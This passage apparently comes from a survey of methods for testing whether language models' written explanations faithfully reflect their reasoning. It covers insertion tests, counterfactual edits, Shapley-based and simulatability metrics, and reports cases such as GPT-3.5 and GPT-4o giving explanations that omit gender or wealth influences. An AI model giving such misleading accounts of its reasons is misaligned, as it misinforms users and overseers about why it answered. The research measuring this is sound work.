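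Atanasova and colleagues trained small T5 models to answer and explain, then inserted text into the inputs. They tried insertions proposed by another T5 model as well as random adjectives and adverbs. For 31% to 37% of e-SNLI pairs, depending on how they had trained the model, the two methods together found an insertion that changed the answer but did not appear in the explanation. The range was 49% to 59% for CoS-E and 43% to 52% for ComVE, a task of picking which of two sentences violates common sense. Models that explained before answering were not consistently more or less faithful than the others.

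These percentages count only the failures that a search found, so they rise as the search becomes more thorough. For one e-SNLI model, inserting random words revealed failures in 20% of the pairs, the trained editor in 27%, and the two together in 37%. Atanasova and colleagues warn against reading the figures as overall rates of unfaithfulness. They also acknowledge that an inserted word could change the answer indirectly, by shifting the model's focus to other words.

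Matching words exactly can also cause the test to flag a faithful explanation as unfaithful. If the word "carelessly" changed the answer and the explanation was "Sam rushed the washing", the test would miss the connection. The researchers checked 800 cases by hand and found no such paraphrases, but their models had learned to imitate short human explanations. A current chat model may well paraphrase more freely.

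### Rebuilding the input from the explanation

A companion test builds a new input from only the reasons in the explanation and checks whether the model gives the same answer. This is possible because many e-SNLI explanations follow a template. For instance, a model labelled a pair "neutral" and generated the explanation "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." Atanasova and colleagues turned this into the premise "People are talking" and the hypothesis "They are having a chat". The model labelled the new pair "entailment", which contradicts its explanation.

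They could rebuild 39% to 45% of the e-SNLI pairs this way. According to their table, 7.7% to 9.7% of all pairs failed, though their text gives a maximum of 14%. Among the rebuilt pairs alone, 17% to 24% failed. For ComVE, where they replaced the sensible sentence with the explanation, the failure rate was 23% to 40%. They found no way to rebuild the questions in CoS-E, whose explanations have no regular form.

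One could rebuild the plates question by hand as "The plates are clean and dry. Where does Sam put them?" But a model that answers "cupboard" whenever the input contains "plates" would still pass. Failing the test can show that the stated reason is not enough to produce the answer, but passing does not show that the model used that reason.

### Measuring how far the answer moves

*The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) points out two flaws in the insertion test. An explanation that repeats the entire input always passes, because it always contains the inserted word. The test also measures only whether the top answer changes, so a shift in an answer's probability from 49% to 51% counts but one from 1% to 49% does not. In the plates table, inserting "carelessly" brings the model close to changing its answer, but the test does not count this effect.

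Their correlational counterfactual test (CCT) first measures how far an insertion moves the probabilities. If P(*a*) is the probability of answer *a* before the insertion and Q(*a*) the probability afterwards, the total variation distance is

TVD = ½ Σₐ |P(*a*) − Q(*a*)|.

The score is the correlation between this distance and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word:

CCT = [(mean TVD if mentioned − mean TVD if not) / standard deviation of TVD] × √(*s*(1 − *s*)),

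where *s* is the share of insertions that the explanations mention. CLUE's entropy measure has the same form, with the change in uncertainty in place of TVD.

The four insertions in the plates table have distances of 0.02, 0.38, 0.75 and 0.60, and the explanations mention only "greasy", whose distance is 0.75. The score is therefore [(0.75 − 0.33) / 0.275] × 0.433 ≈ 0.66. If the model had also mentioned "blue", the score would be 0.86. A model that repeats the entire input gets no score, because it mentions every inserted word and the calculation needs some that are left out.

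In one example, the premise is that three people are riding in a carriage pulled by four horses, and the hypothesis is that the horses are scrawny. Llama 2 70B answered "neutral" with a probability of 75%. After the researchers described the horses as "joyous", it answered "contradiction" with a probability of 94% and explained, "The horses are joyous, so they are not scrawny." The total variation distance (TVD) between the two predictions was 0.70. The explanation mentions the word that changed the answer, so it counts in the model's favor even though joyous horses can be scrawny.

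The two tests can rank explanations in opposite orders. When Llama 2 70B answered first and explained afterwards, it failed the original test least often on ECQA:

| Dataset | Answer changed, word not mentioned (%) | CCT |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 29.3 | 0.411 |
| ECQA | 24.1 | 0.083 |
| ComVE | 70.0 | 0.172 |

Siegel and colleagues suggest that ECQA explanations do well on the original test because they are long and repeat much of the question. This matters for contrastive explanations because an explanation that refutes every option will mention many words whether or not they affected the answer.

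Having the model explain before it answered did not reliably improve faithfulness. It lowered the score on the Correlational Counterfactual Test (CCT) for all three sizes of Llama 2 on e-SNLI but raised it for all three on ComVE.

The CCT has another limitation when an explanation concerns one foil, because TVD adds up changes across all the answers. Suppose the word "cold" changes the probability of cupboard from 0.80 to 0.40, dishwasher from 0.10 to 0.05 and oven from 0.10 to 0.55. The TVD is 0.45, but the cupboard is still eight times as likely as the dishwasher. An explanation of "why the cupboard and not the dishwasher" therefore need not mention the cold, but leaving it out would lower its CCT score. The relative score that Jacovi and colleagues used for classifiers would be a better measure of impact here, because it compares only the fact and the foil.

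### When the probabilities are hidden

Many commercial models return only text. For these, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, replace TVD with a yes or no for whether the answer changed. Let *a* and *b* be the numbers of answer-changing insertions that the explanations do and do not mention, and *c* and *d* the same for insertions that leave the answer alone. The score, called phi-CCT, is

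φ = (*ad* − *bc*) / √[(*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)].

For the plates table, this is (1 × 2 − 1 × 0) / √(2 × 2 × 1 × 3) ≈ 0.58. The phi-CCT is again insensitive to small shifts, but this matters little in practice. Across the settings the researchers tested, it accounted for 92% of the variance in the CCT, compared with 9% for the original insertion test. Including the words that had no effect made the most difference.

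Both correlations depend on how often insertions change the answer, which is rare for a strong model. Only 1.4% of insertions changed the answer of Qwen 2.5 72B on ComVE. For example, a model's long explanations might mention 90% of the inserted words that changed its answer and 50% of those that did not, while its short ones mention 40% and 10%. If half of all insertions change the answer, phi-CCT is higher for the long explanations (0.44 versus 0.35). If only 1.4% do, it is higher for the short ones (0.12 versus 0.09), even though the explanations mention each kind of word at the same rates as before.

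Siegel and colleagues therefore ask for explanations of several lengths, plot the two rates of mention against each other, and measure the area under the curve. The area is 0.5 if mentions carry no information and 1 if they are perfect. For the imaginary model, it is about 0.76, no matter how rare the changes are.

Their study tested 75 models. Faithfulness rose with accuracy and, within each family, with size, but large models still failed some tests badly. In one example, the premise describes a man sweeping the ground while someone enters a building, and the hypothesis is that the man is outdoors. Qwen 2.5 72B answered "neutral", explaining that he could be sweeping inside. When the researchers described the building as "greyish", the model switched to "entailment" with 94% probability and explained that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors.

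The trend may not hold when people would reject a model's real reasons, such as a job applicant's gender, because the model then can't give an explanation that is both faithful and convincing. On common-sense questions, an accurate model's real reasons are usually ones that people would accept, so it can give such an explanation.

### Changing a concept instead of a word

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the genders and left everything else the same, it chose the older candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality but never gender. Inserting random adjectives into the input is unlikely to expose such a bias, because changing a person's gender means changing several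 words together.

Their method has a second language model list the concepts in a question, such as the candidates' ages or genders, and rewrite the question with one concept changed or removed. They sample 50 responses to each version and compute two numbers for every concept:

- The causal effect is the average distance between the answer probabilities for the changed and original questions, measured as Σₐ Q(*a*) log [Q(*a*) / P(*a*)], with Q for the changed question and P for the original.
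- The explanation-implied effect is the share of explanations, across all versions, that present the concept as a reason.

Faithfulness is the correlation, across the concepts in a question, between a concept's effect on the model's answer and how often the explanations mention it. One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asks who is incompetent. The men's wealth had an effect of 0.64 on GPT-4o's answers, but no explanation mentioned it. Every explanation mentioned the tasks the men were doing, which had an effect of 0.03, and none mentioned the activity they had signed up for, which also had an effect of 0.03. The correlation across these three concepts is −0.5. Because three is very few for a correlation, Matton and colleagues combine information from similar questions, which gives −0.34 with a 90% interval from −0.92 to 0.28.

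GPT-4o almost always answered "undetermined" and explained that the situation was ambiguous. Without the wealth information, it often picked the man asking for help, though the situation was just as ambiguous. So a faithful answer to "Why 'undetermined' and not the man asking for help?" would have to mention wealth. The researchers attribute this difference to safety training that makes models cautious about social groups.

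Average faithfulness on these social questions was 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. On medical exam questions it was 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34, respectively. With 30 questions per dataset, the intervals overlap too much to rank the models. GPT-3.5 scored highest, but its explanations left out the influence of social bias more often than GPT-4o's did, which may be worse than leaving out the influence of caution.

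Changing one concept at a time can miss a concept's influence on the model's answer when another concept carries the same information. If a patient's notes mention both a very low weight and a refusal to eat, removing only one may leave the answer unchanged because the other remains. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail on correlated concepts, and suggest changing several at once.

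### Turning the explanation into a new hypothesis

For natural language inference, a test can also use what the explanation states about the words it mentions. Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2023), in *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI*, extract two phrases from the explanation, A and B, and use them to rewrite the hypothesis. The label that the model should then give follows from the original label:

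| Original label | Explanation | New hypothesis | Expected label |
|---|---|---|---|
| entailment | A is the same as B | B in place of A | entailment |
| contradiction | A is not B | B in place of A | entailment |
| neutral | A does not imply B | a version with A | entailment |
| neutral | A does not imply B | a version with B | neutral |

In their experiments the premise is a photo. For one photo, the hypothesis is that people are playing the piano, and the explanation for "contradiction" is that they are playing woodwind instruments instead. The new hypothesis is "There are people playing woodwind instruments", and the model should label it "entailment". If it still answers "contradiction", its behavior does not fit the explanation. The score is

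FTC = 1 − *d*(model's label probabilities, expected label),

where *d* is a distance, in the simplest version 0 for the expected label and 1 for any other.

The rule for contradictions assumes that the explanation names the only conflict. In the clay sculpture example, the premise describes a woman and a young child making sculptures, and the hypothesis is "A man and woman painting on canvas". LIREx explained the contradiction by saying that a young child is not a man. Replacing "man" gives "A young child and woman painting on canvas", which should be an entailment under the rule. It is still a contradiction, because the two are making sculptures. A model that correctly answers "contradiction" would therefore fail the test, even if the mismatch between child and man had been enough to decide its first answer. The rule also covers only one foil, entailment, and never tests what would make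 the pair neutral.

To validate the score, Sia and colleagues had people write and label new hypotheses, then checked whether the score was higher when the model agreed with the human label. The versions of FTC reached 0.58 to 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, while two earlier metrics reached 0.40 to 0.65. They note that the comparison favors FTC because the procedure resembles the way FTC works. They had also excluded cases where people disagreed with the label that the rules predicted, and the results were negative when they put those cases back.

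### Asking the model for the edit

A contrastive explanation implies a prediction about how the model would answer a changed input. If a model's explanation is that the plates go in the cupboard and not the dishwasher because they are clean, it should choose the dishwasher when the plates are dirty. One can ask the model for an edit to the input that would make it give the foil, apply the edit and run the model again. Unlike MiCE, this test needs only a chat interface.

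*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) illustrates the test with a job application. Llama 2 70B rejected a candidate for a software job. When asked for a minimal change that would make it accept, it replaced a biology degree with one in computer science. The researchers then submitted the edited résumé in a new session, and the model accepted it. The new session is essential because in the old one the model could have accepted the résumé merely because it had just seen the request for one it would accept.

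The researchers ran two related checks. In one, the model lists the words it needs for its answer, and the researchers hide them. In the other, the model hides the words itself. If the explanation is faithful, the model should then be unable to answer. The results varied by model and task. On film reviews, the most faithful explanations were edits for Llama 2, lists of words for Mistral 7B and hidden words for Falcon 40B. Llama 2 70B's edits worked consistently on the reviews but not on the two question-answering tasks or the inference task. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) still relied mainly on the same three checks.

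Madsen and colleagues compared naming the foil, by asking for a specific new answer, with asking for any different answer. The wording hardly mattered when there were two labels. It made a difference on the question-answering tasks, where there were several options and a request for any different answer had several right responses.

Madsen and colleagues kept only inputs that the model had classified correctly, which leaves out the mistakes that most need explaining. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, avoid this by asking for the opposite of whatever the model had answered. They tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models on film reviews and e-SNLI, and defined faithfulness as the flip rate, the share of edits that change the model's answer:

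flip rate = (number of inputs with *f*(*x′*) ≠ *f*(*x*)) / *N*,

where *x* is the original input, *x′* the edited one and *N* the number of inputs.

The flip rate rose with model size (a correlation of 0.87). When the researchers controlled for dataset, model family and prompt, each doubling in size went with a 12-percentage-point increase in the flip rate. A model ten times larger would correspond to an increase of about 40 points, though the increase must slow as the rate nears 100%. Larger models also placed more of their edits on words that people had marked as evidence.

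Changing the prompt could make explanations more plausible but less faithful. When Kalyvas and colleagues had models name their reasons before editing, the edits became smaller and matched the human markings better, but they flipped the answer less often.

A flip rate that counts every edit for which *f*(*x′*) ≠ *f*(*x*) is suitable when there are only two labels. With more labels, it also counts an edit that was meant to change the prediction to "dishwasher" but changed it to "oven". A contrastive test should require *f*(*x′*) to be the foil and report other changes separately.

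Some edits also succeed without revealing anything. A model could add "Sam loads the dishwasher", which gives away the new answer, or rewrite the whole question. And a successful edit supports a written explanation only if it changes the fact that the explanation cites. A test of "the cupboard and not the dishwasher, because the plates are clean" could therefore go as follows:

1. Ask for the smallest edit that would make the model answer "dishwasher", without naming any of the options.
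2. Check that the edit makes the plates dirty and leaves the rest alone.
3. Run the edited question in a new session and record whether the answer is "dishwasher", "oven" or still "cupboard".
4. Run a control edit of similar length that does not affect cleanliness, as Rastogi did with the film profiles.

If the model's edit fails the second step, the tester can write an edit that passes and continue to the third. A failure there is then evidence against the explanation itself. The conclusion is weaker when the model's own edit fails to flip the answer because, as Madsen and colleagues point out, another prompt might have produced an edit that worked.

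### Does consistency amount to faithfulness?

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that none of these tests measures faithfulness. The tests compare a model's outputs with one another, so they can show that the outputs are consistent, but not that the explanation describes the process behind the answer. A model might produce its answers and explanations by separate processes whose results usually agree.

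They also ran eight tests on 11 models and five tasks, and the results varied widely. On e-SNLI, the share of Llama 2 7B's explanations that passed ranged from 1% to 65% across the tests. GPT-2's answers hardly change when its input does, so it often scored close to 0% or 100%, depending on whether the test counts an unchanged answer as a failure or a success. This disagreement shows that the tests are not interchangeable, but not that they all fail to measure faithfulness. Some were designed for explanations written after the answer, and others for chains of thought, where the aim is often to find out whether the answer depends on the written reasoning.

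Siegel and colleagues reply that if changing an input changes the answer, the model's reasoning depends on that input. An explanation can report this dependence or omit it. The reply is convincing for explanations like the one about the plates, which attributes the answer to a fact in the question and makes no claim about how the model processed it. The objection is stronger for explanations that describe a series of steps, because many different processes could react to the same edits in the same way. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) addresses the separate question of whether a particular score can detect unfaithfulness.

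### Comparing the sources of answer and explanation

Parcalabescu and Frank's alternative, CC-SHAP, needs no specially written edits. It estimates how much each input word contributes to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two patterns. Each contribution is a Shapley value, the average change in the output's probability when the word is added while different sets of the other words are hidden. For an explanation, the method calculates this value for each generated word and averages the results.

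After scaling, each input word *j* has a contribution *pⱼ* to the answer and *eⱼ* to the explanation. The score is their cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1:

CC-SHAP = Σⱼ *pⱼeⱼ* / √(Σⱼ *pⱼ*² × Σⱼ *eⱼ*²).

Suppose "washed", "dried" and "plates" contribute 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 to the answer "cupboard". If they contribute 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to the explanation, the score is 0.98. If the explanation comes mostly from "plates", with contributions of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the score is 0.45.

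Real scores were much lower, ranging from −0.11 to 0.18 for explanations written after the answer on e-SNLI. The chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral scored higher than the versions without chat training. The method takes about four minutes per example. Parcalabescu and Frank describe it as a step towards measuring faithfulness, but say it still measures self-consistency.

Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, criticize the use of Shapley values because hiding arbitrary words creates inputs unlike anything the model has seen. They use activation patching, which works on the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes for each word at each layer:

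1. Run the model on the original input and save its hidden states.
2. Replace a few words so that a different answer becomes correct, and run it again.
3. Repeat the second run with one hidden state restored from the first, and measure how much this raises the probability of the original output.

Repeating the third step for every word and layer gives a map of the states that matter. Yeo and colleagues make one map for the answer and one for the explanation. Their score, Causal Faithfulness, is again the cosine similarity, here between the two maps.

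The internal methods also give conflicting results. On CoS-E, the chat versions of Gemma 2 with 9 and 27 billion parameters had nearly the same Causal Faithfulness scores (39 and 37 out of 100) and similar insertion test scores (57 and 59), but their CC-SHAP scores were 89 and 15.

According to Sun, methods that use a model's internals usually depend on assumptions about which hidden states, concepts or other representations are relevant. CC-SHAP and Causal Faithfulness also depend on the assumption that a faithful explanation draws on the same words or states as the answer. Parcalabescu and Frank consider it necessary for faithfulness that the input words contribute similarly to the answer and the explanation. This is doubtful, because an engineer who had tested a model thoroughly could describe its reasons accurately without sharing any of its hidden states, and the model itself might also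 report its reasons using different states from those that produced its answer.

Similar patterns are not sufficient either, because neither score depends on what the explanation means. "The plates are clean" and "The plates are not clean" could draw on the same input words to the same degree, but at most one can be the reason for the answer. Causal Faithfulness also requires access to the model's hidden states, so changing the input remains the practical way to test an explanation from a model available only through a chat interface.

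## Testing whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour

Someone who understands why a model chose an answer should be better at predicting what it will answer. How well an observer can make such predictions is the model's simulatability. The observer, called the simulator, can be a person or a second model. In the basic test, the simulator predicts the target model's answers without explanations and then with them, and the score is the difference:

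gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without them.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes two versions of the test. In forward simulation, the simulator predicts the answer that the explanation is about. In counterfactual simulation, it receives that answer and predicts how the target model will answer an altered question.

### When the explanation gives away the answer

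Suppose the target model wrongly answers "oven" to the question about Sam's clean plates. A simulator that sees only the question will probably predict "cupboard". Given the explanation "Sam puts the plates in the oven", it will correctly predict "oven". The explanation scores well for improving the prediction, even though it only states the answer and gives no reason for it, a problem called label leakage. Easy questions cause the opposite problem. If the model answers "cupboard", the simulator can predict that from the question alone, so even an excellent explanation doesn't improve the prediction.

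Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, proposed a score, LAS, that controls for leakage. Their simulator was a T5 model trained to predict the target model's answers. During training they sometimes hid the question and sometimes the explanation, so that the simulator could later work from either one alone. They count an explanation as leaking if the simulator predicts the answer correctly from the explanation alone. The score averages the gains of the two groups:

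LAS = ½ × (gain for leaking explanations + gain for non-leaking explanations).

Here is an invented example with 100 questions:

| | Leaking | Non-leaking | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Predicted correctly without the explanation | 60 | 12 | 72 |
| Predicted correctly with the explanation | 78 | 11 | 89 |
| Gain in percentage points | 22.5 | −5 | 17 |

The explanations raised accuracy by 22.5 points when they gave away the answer and lowered it by 5 points when they did not. LAS is therefore (22.5 − 5) / 2 = 8.75, compared with an unadjusted gain of 17 points.

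The adjustment can reverse a ranking. On CommonsenseQA, the simulator was 92.3% accurate with explanations from a T5 model that answered first and then explained, and 90.1% accurate with explanations written by people. But the model's explanations had an LAS of −1.3, compared with 14.7 for the human explanations. The best-scoring system, which had an LAS of 10.3, wrote a separate explanation for every option, much as NILE does for every label. BLEU scores did not correlate with LAS.

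Hase and colleagues keep leaking explanations in the score because they do not regard leakage as a fault in itself. They estimate with their simulator that about 85% of the human explanations in CoS-E and about 97% of those in e-SNLI leak the answer. The score weights the leaking and non-leaking groups equally, so if 97% of explanations leak, each non-leaking one counts about 32 times as much as each leaking one, and a few unusual explanations can decide the score. The adjustment also leaves some of the credit for leakage in place, since "Sam puts the plates in the oven" still earns the full gain within the leaking group.

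To check the T5 simulator, three of the researchers took its place for 600 examples. They agreed with it fairly well on which explanations leaked (a rank correlation of 0.53) but less well on which ones helped (0.29). Of the 159 explanations that helped T5, only 50 helped the person, who could often already predict the answer from the question.

Crowd workers also rated 200 explained examples from each dataset. Their ratings had no clear relation to LAS, but were higher when the explanation alone revealed the answer. A developer who selects explanations by such ratings may therefore favour those that leak the answer.

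### Measuring the new information

A good explanation for the answer "cupboard" will often mention the cupboard, so it is impractical to ban explanations that reveal the answer. *REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) instead measures what an explanation adds to a sentence that already contains the answer, called a vacuous rationale. For a question about where mushrooms stay fresh, the vacuous rationale is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator."

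They train two evaluator models to produce the answer. One, *g′*, reads only the vacuous sentence *b*, and the other, *g*, reads *b* together with the explanation *r*. For an answer *y*, the score is

REV = log *g*(*y* | *r*, *b*) − log *g′*(*y* | *b*).

For the plates, *b* would be "Sam puts the washed and dried plates in the cupboard." Suppose *g′* gives "cupboard" a probability of 0.70, and *g* gives it 0.95 when given the explanation that clean plates are stored in cupboards. REV is then ln(0.95 / 0.70) ≈ 0.31. An explanation that only repeats *b* would score about zero, and one that supports "dishwasher" would probably score below zero.

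On ECQA, LAS gave the vacuous sentences high scores, while REV gave them low ones. REV also ranked four sources of explanations in the same order as human raters, but LAS did not.

REV measures how well an explanation supports an answer, whether or not the answer is right. Chen and colleagues used it to score chains of thought from GPT-3 and LaMDA on CommonsenseQA. GPT-3 answered 77% correctly and LaMDA only 59%, yet their average REV scores were 0.92 and 0.99 respectively. Both models usually gave informative reasons for whatever they answered, but REV does not check whether those reasons are true.

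Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, point out another weakness. The vacuous sentence may reveal the answer so completely that no explanation can add anything. If *g′* already gives "cupboard" a probability of 0.99, the highest possible REV score is ln(1 / 0.99) ≈ 0.01. Their own method, RORA, tries to make the evaluator ignore the leaked words:

1. Train a small, simple model to predict the answer from the explanation alone, and find the words it relies on. Such a model cannot follow much reasoning, so these words are probably leaks.
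2. Have an editor based on MiCE rewrite those words to suit each possible answer, leaving the rest of the explanation alone.
3. Train the evaluator on all the versions, with a penalty for using features that differ between them.

The score is log *p*(*y* | *x*, *r*) − log *p*(*y* | *x*), where *x* is the question and the first probability comes from the evaluator trained to ignore leaks.

Jiang and colleagues tested the scores on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. For a question about Chuck Norris riding a horse, the human explanation states that Norris is a person, that horses are bigger than people and that people can ride horses. The researchers added leaks to such explanations or replaced them with leaks:

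| Explanation | LAS | REV | RORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The facts | 0.024 | −0.038 | 0.115 |
| The facts and "The answer is True" | undefined | 0.145 | 0.119 |
| The question and answer reworded as a statement | 0.131 | −0.005 | 0.043 |
| "The answer is True" alone | undefined | 0.147 | 0.038 |

Scores can be compared only within a column. RORA ranks the two explanations that contain the facts above the two that don't. LAS scores the reworded question higher than the facts, and it is undefined when every explanation leaks, because the non-leaking group is empty. REV gives its highest score to the bare answer. For explanations written by four language models, RORA's correlation with human ratings was 0.36, compared with 0.05 for REV.

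That is still a modest correlation, and RORA does not check facts either. It measures how well an explanation supports the dataset's answer, so a high score is evidence that the explanation is an informative argument for that answer, but little evidence of what led a target model to it.

### Predicting answers to new questions

People who read an explanation have usually seen the answer, so they don't need to predict it, but they may well want to know what the model will do next time. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, therefore tested whether explanations help people predict the model's answers to new questions, a property they called counterfactual simulatability.

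In one example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT (a bacon sandwich) in Casablanca, explaining that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. A reader would then expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is also hard to find there, but GPT-4 said it is not. The explanation was sensible, but it would mislead a reader about GPT-4's behaviour.

Their test has four steps:

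1. The target model answers a question *x* and gives an explanation.
2. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write related questions that the explanation should help to answer.
3. People state what the explanation implies the target model will answer to each new question, or that it implies nothing.
4. The target model answers the new questions.

Write *C* for the set of new questions about which the explanation implies something. Precision is the share of predictions that come true:

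precision = (number of correct predictions in *C*) / (number of questions in *C*).

Generality measures how varied the questions in *C* are:

generality = 1 − average similarity between two questions in *C*.

Suppose four new questions about Sam involve greasy plates, clean bowls, cracked plates and clean mugs. The explanation about clean plates implies "dishwasher" for the greasy plates and "cupboard" for the bowls and mugs, but it implies no answer for the cracked plates. If the model answers "cupboard" for the bowls, the mugs and the greasy plates, it matches two of the three implied answers, so precision is 2/3. An explanation that applies only to clean mugs might have perfect precision, but its generality would be low.

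On StrategyQA, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. It was higher, at 85% to 93%, on a task of choosing which of two replies people would prefer. Chains of thought were about as precise as explanations written after the answer. To check the test, Chen and colleagues made the model justify the opposite answer to questions it had answered correctly. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the test can detect explanations that do not match the model's behaviour.

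People also rated how plausible the explanations were. Their plausibility scores correlated at 0.388 with one another but at only 0.012 with precision. Training a model to write explanations that people like may therefore not improve the explanations' precision.

Noise could explain some of the weakness of this correlation. Each StrategyQA explanation had ten new questions, and people could infer an answer to about 59% of them, so each precision score is based on about six predictions. Noise from such small samples pushes a correlation towards zero, so the true correlation may be somewhat stronger than 0.012, though nothing in the data suggests a strong one.

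Precision also has no baseline for how well people predict the model's answers without an explanation. Most people could predict a model's answer to "Can penguins fly?" without one. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, returned to StrategyQA and measured prediction accuracy with and without the explanation. Explanations helped both people and two language models acting as simulators. The average gain was about 31 points for the weaker simulator and 15 for the stronger one, which could already predict more of the answers without explanations.

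These gains probably overstate what the simulators learned. The simulators could decline to predict, and without explanations the weaker one was right on only 40.5% of one set of yes-or-no questions, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Part of its gain may have come from declining less often.

*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to longer outputs. Explanations helped people predict how a model would summarize news articles, but there was much room for improvement when the model gave medical suggestions. The researchers conclude that the test may suit skill-based tasks better than knowledge-based ones. This makes sense because an explanation like "I put the most important event first" applies to any article, while a reason for recommending one treatment may reveal little about the model's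 knowledge of another.

### New questions from real data

Questions written by a language model may be odd or irrelevant, or may test what the target model knows more than how it decides. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) instead takes its altered questions from seven existing datasets. Six are tables of records about heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, employees, incomes and bank customers. The seventh, Moral Machines, contains dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one of two groups.

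The researchers sorted numbers such as age into ranges in each of the six tables and turned every record into a short description. The altered version of a question was another record that differed in at most two features. For example, one question describes a married saleswoman with a bachelor's degree, an entry-level job, low pay and less than three years at the company, and asks whether she will leave soon. In the altered version, she has a postgraduate degree and has been there for three to five years. The researchers also made sure that each group of similar records included both possible correct answers.

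They sampled 1,000 pairs of questions from each dataset and tested 18 target models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. Five other language models served as simulators. Each received the original question, the target model's answer and the altered question, and made one prediction without the explanation and one with it.

A gain of five points means more when only ten points are available than when 40 are. Mayne and colleagues therefore divide the gain by the largest gain possible, and call the result normalized simulatability gain (NSG):

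NSG = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

An NSG of 1 means that the explanations made every prediction correct, 0 means they made no difference, and a negative value means they misled the simulators.

For Gemma 3 4B, the simulators were right 70.37% of the time without explanations and 81.19% with them. The gain is 10.82 points out of a possible 29.63, so NSG is 36.5%. This gain is net, because explanations also turn some correct predictions into errors.

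That was the highest score among the 18 models. The lowest was 11.0%, for Qwen 3 0.6B, where accuracy rose by 3.8 points. Larger models did better within the Qwen 3 family, but size made no clear difference among the commercial models.

A model with a lower NSG can still be easier to predict from its explanations. Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 28.4%, but simulators given its explanations reached 81.4% accuracy, slightly higher than for Gemma 3 4B. This is because the simulators were already better at predicting Opus without any explanation.

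NSG also varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. It was 42.8% for diabetes and 6.0% for the moral dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4%. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let the car continue and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. With the genders swapped, it chose to swerve.

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five simulators predict wrongly after reading it. This happened in about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model. These figures include cases where the simulators would have been wrong anyway, so they are upper limits on how often the explanation caused the shared error.

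Some prediction errors are unavoidable because a model may answer the same question differently each time, but most of the shortfall in NSG must have other causes. A simulator that always predicted the model's most common answer to each question would reach an NSG of 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, whereas the measured scores were 35.6% and 34.9%.

The result may not extend to open-ended tasks. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests how two Qwen models explained unusual behaviour and mistakes in longer conversations. Across five simulators, the models' ordinary explanations did not improve predictions of their behaviour over the conversation alone. After the researchers trained the models to explain themselves, the explanations helped weak simulators but hurt strong ones, because they contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong.

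### Written reasons and feature scores

An explanation can come from the target model's own account of itself, or from measuring which parts of the input affect an answer and putting the result into words. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), Hong and Roth compared the two approaches on SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages that includes questions the passages do not answer.

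The test used 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about the same passage. Three small models answered both questions in each pair and explained their answer to one. GPT-5 mini then predicted each model's answer to the other question, with and without the explanation. The measured explanations came from MExGen, which altered parts of the input and recorded how the output changed. One version used a template to present the most influential sentence or word, with wording such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". In another, a language model rewrote the same evidence more fluently.

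The table gives the gain in exactly correct predictions, in percentage points:

| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence, in a template | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Sentence and words, in a template | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Self-explanation written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Measured evidence, rewritten fluently | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
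| Most influential word, in a template | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

A stiff template quoting a whole sentence was much more useful than a fluent rewriting of the evidence, and it also beat the explanations the models wrote after answering. A developer who can run the target model many times may therefore do better to measure which sentences influence its answer than to ask for a short justification.

The lead of the chains of thought needs more careful interpretation. In one case, the new question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the simulator first predicted 1890. The chain of thought included the fact that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, and the simulator then correctly predicted that the target model would give no answer. That fact is about the passage and would help to predict any model that reads it accurately.

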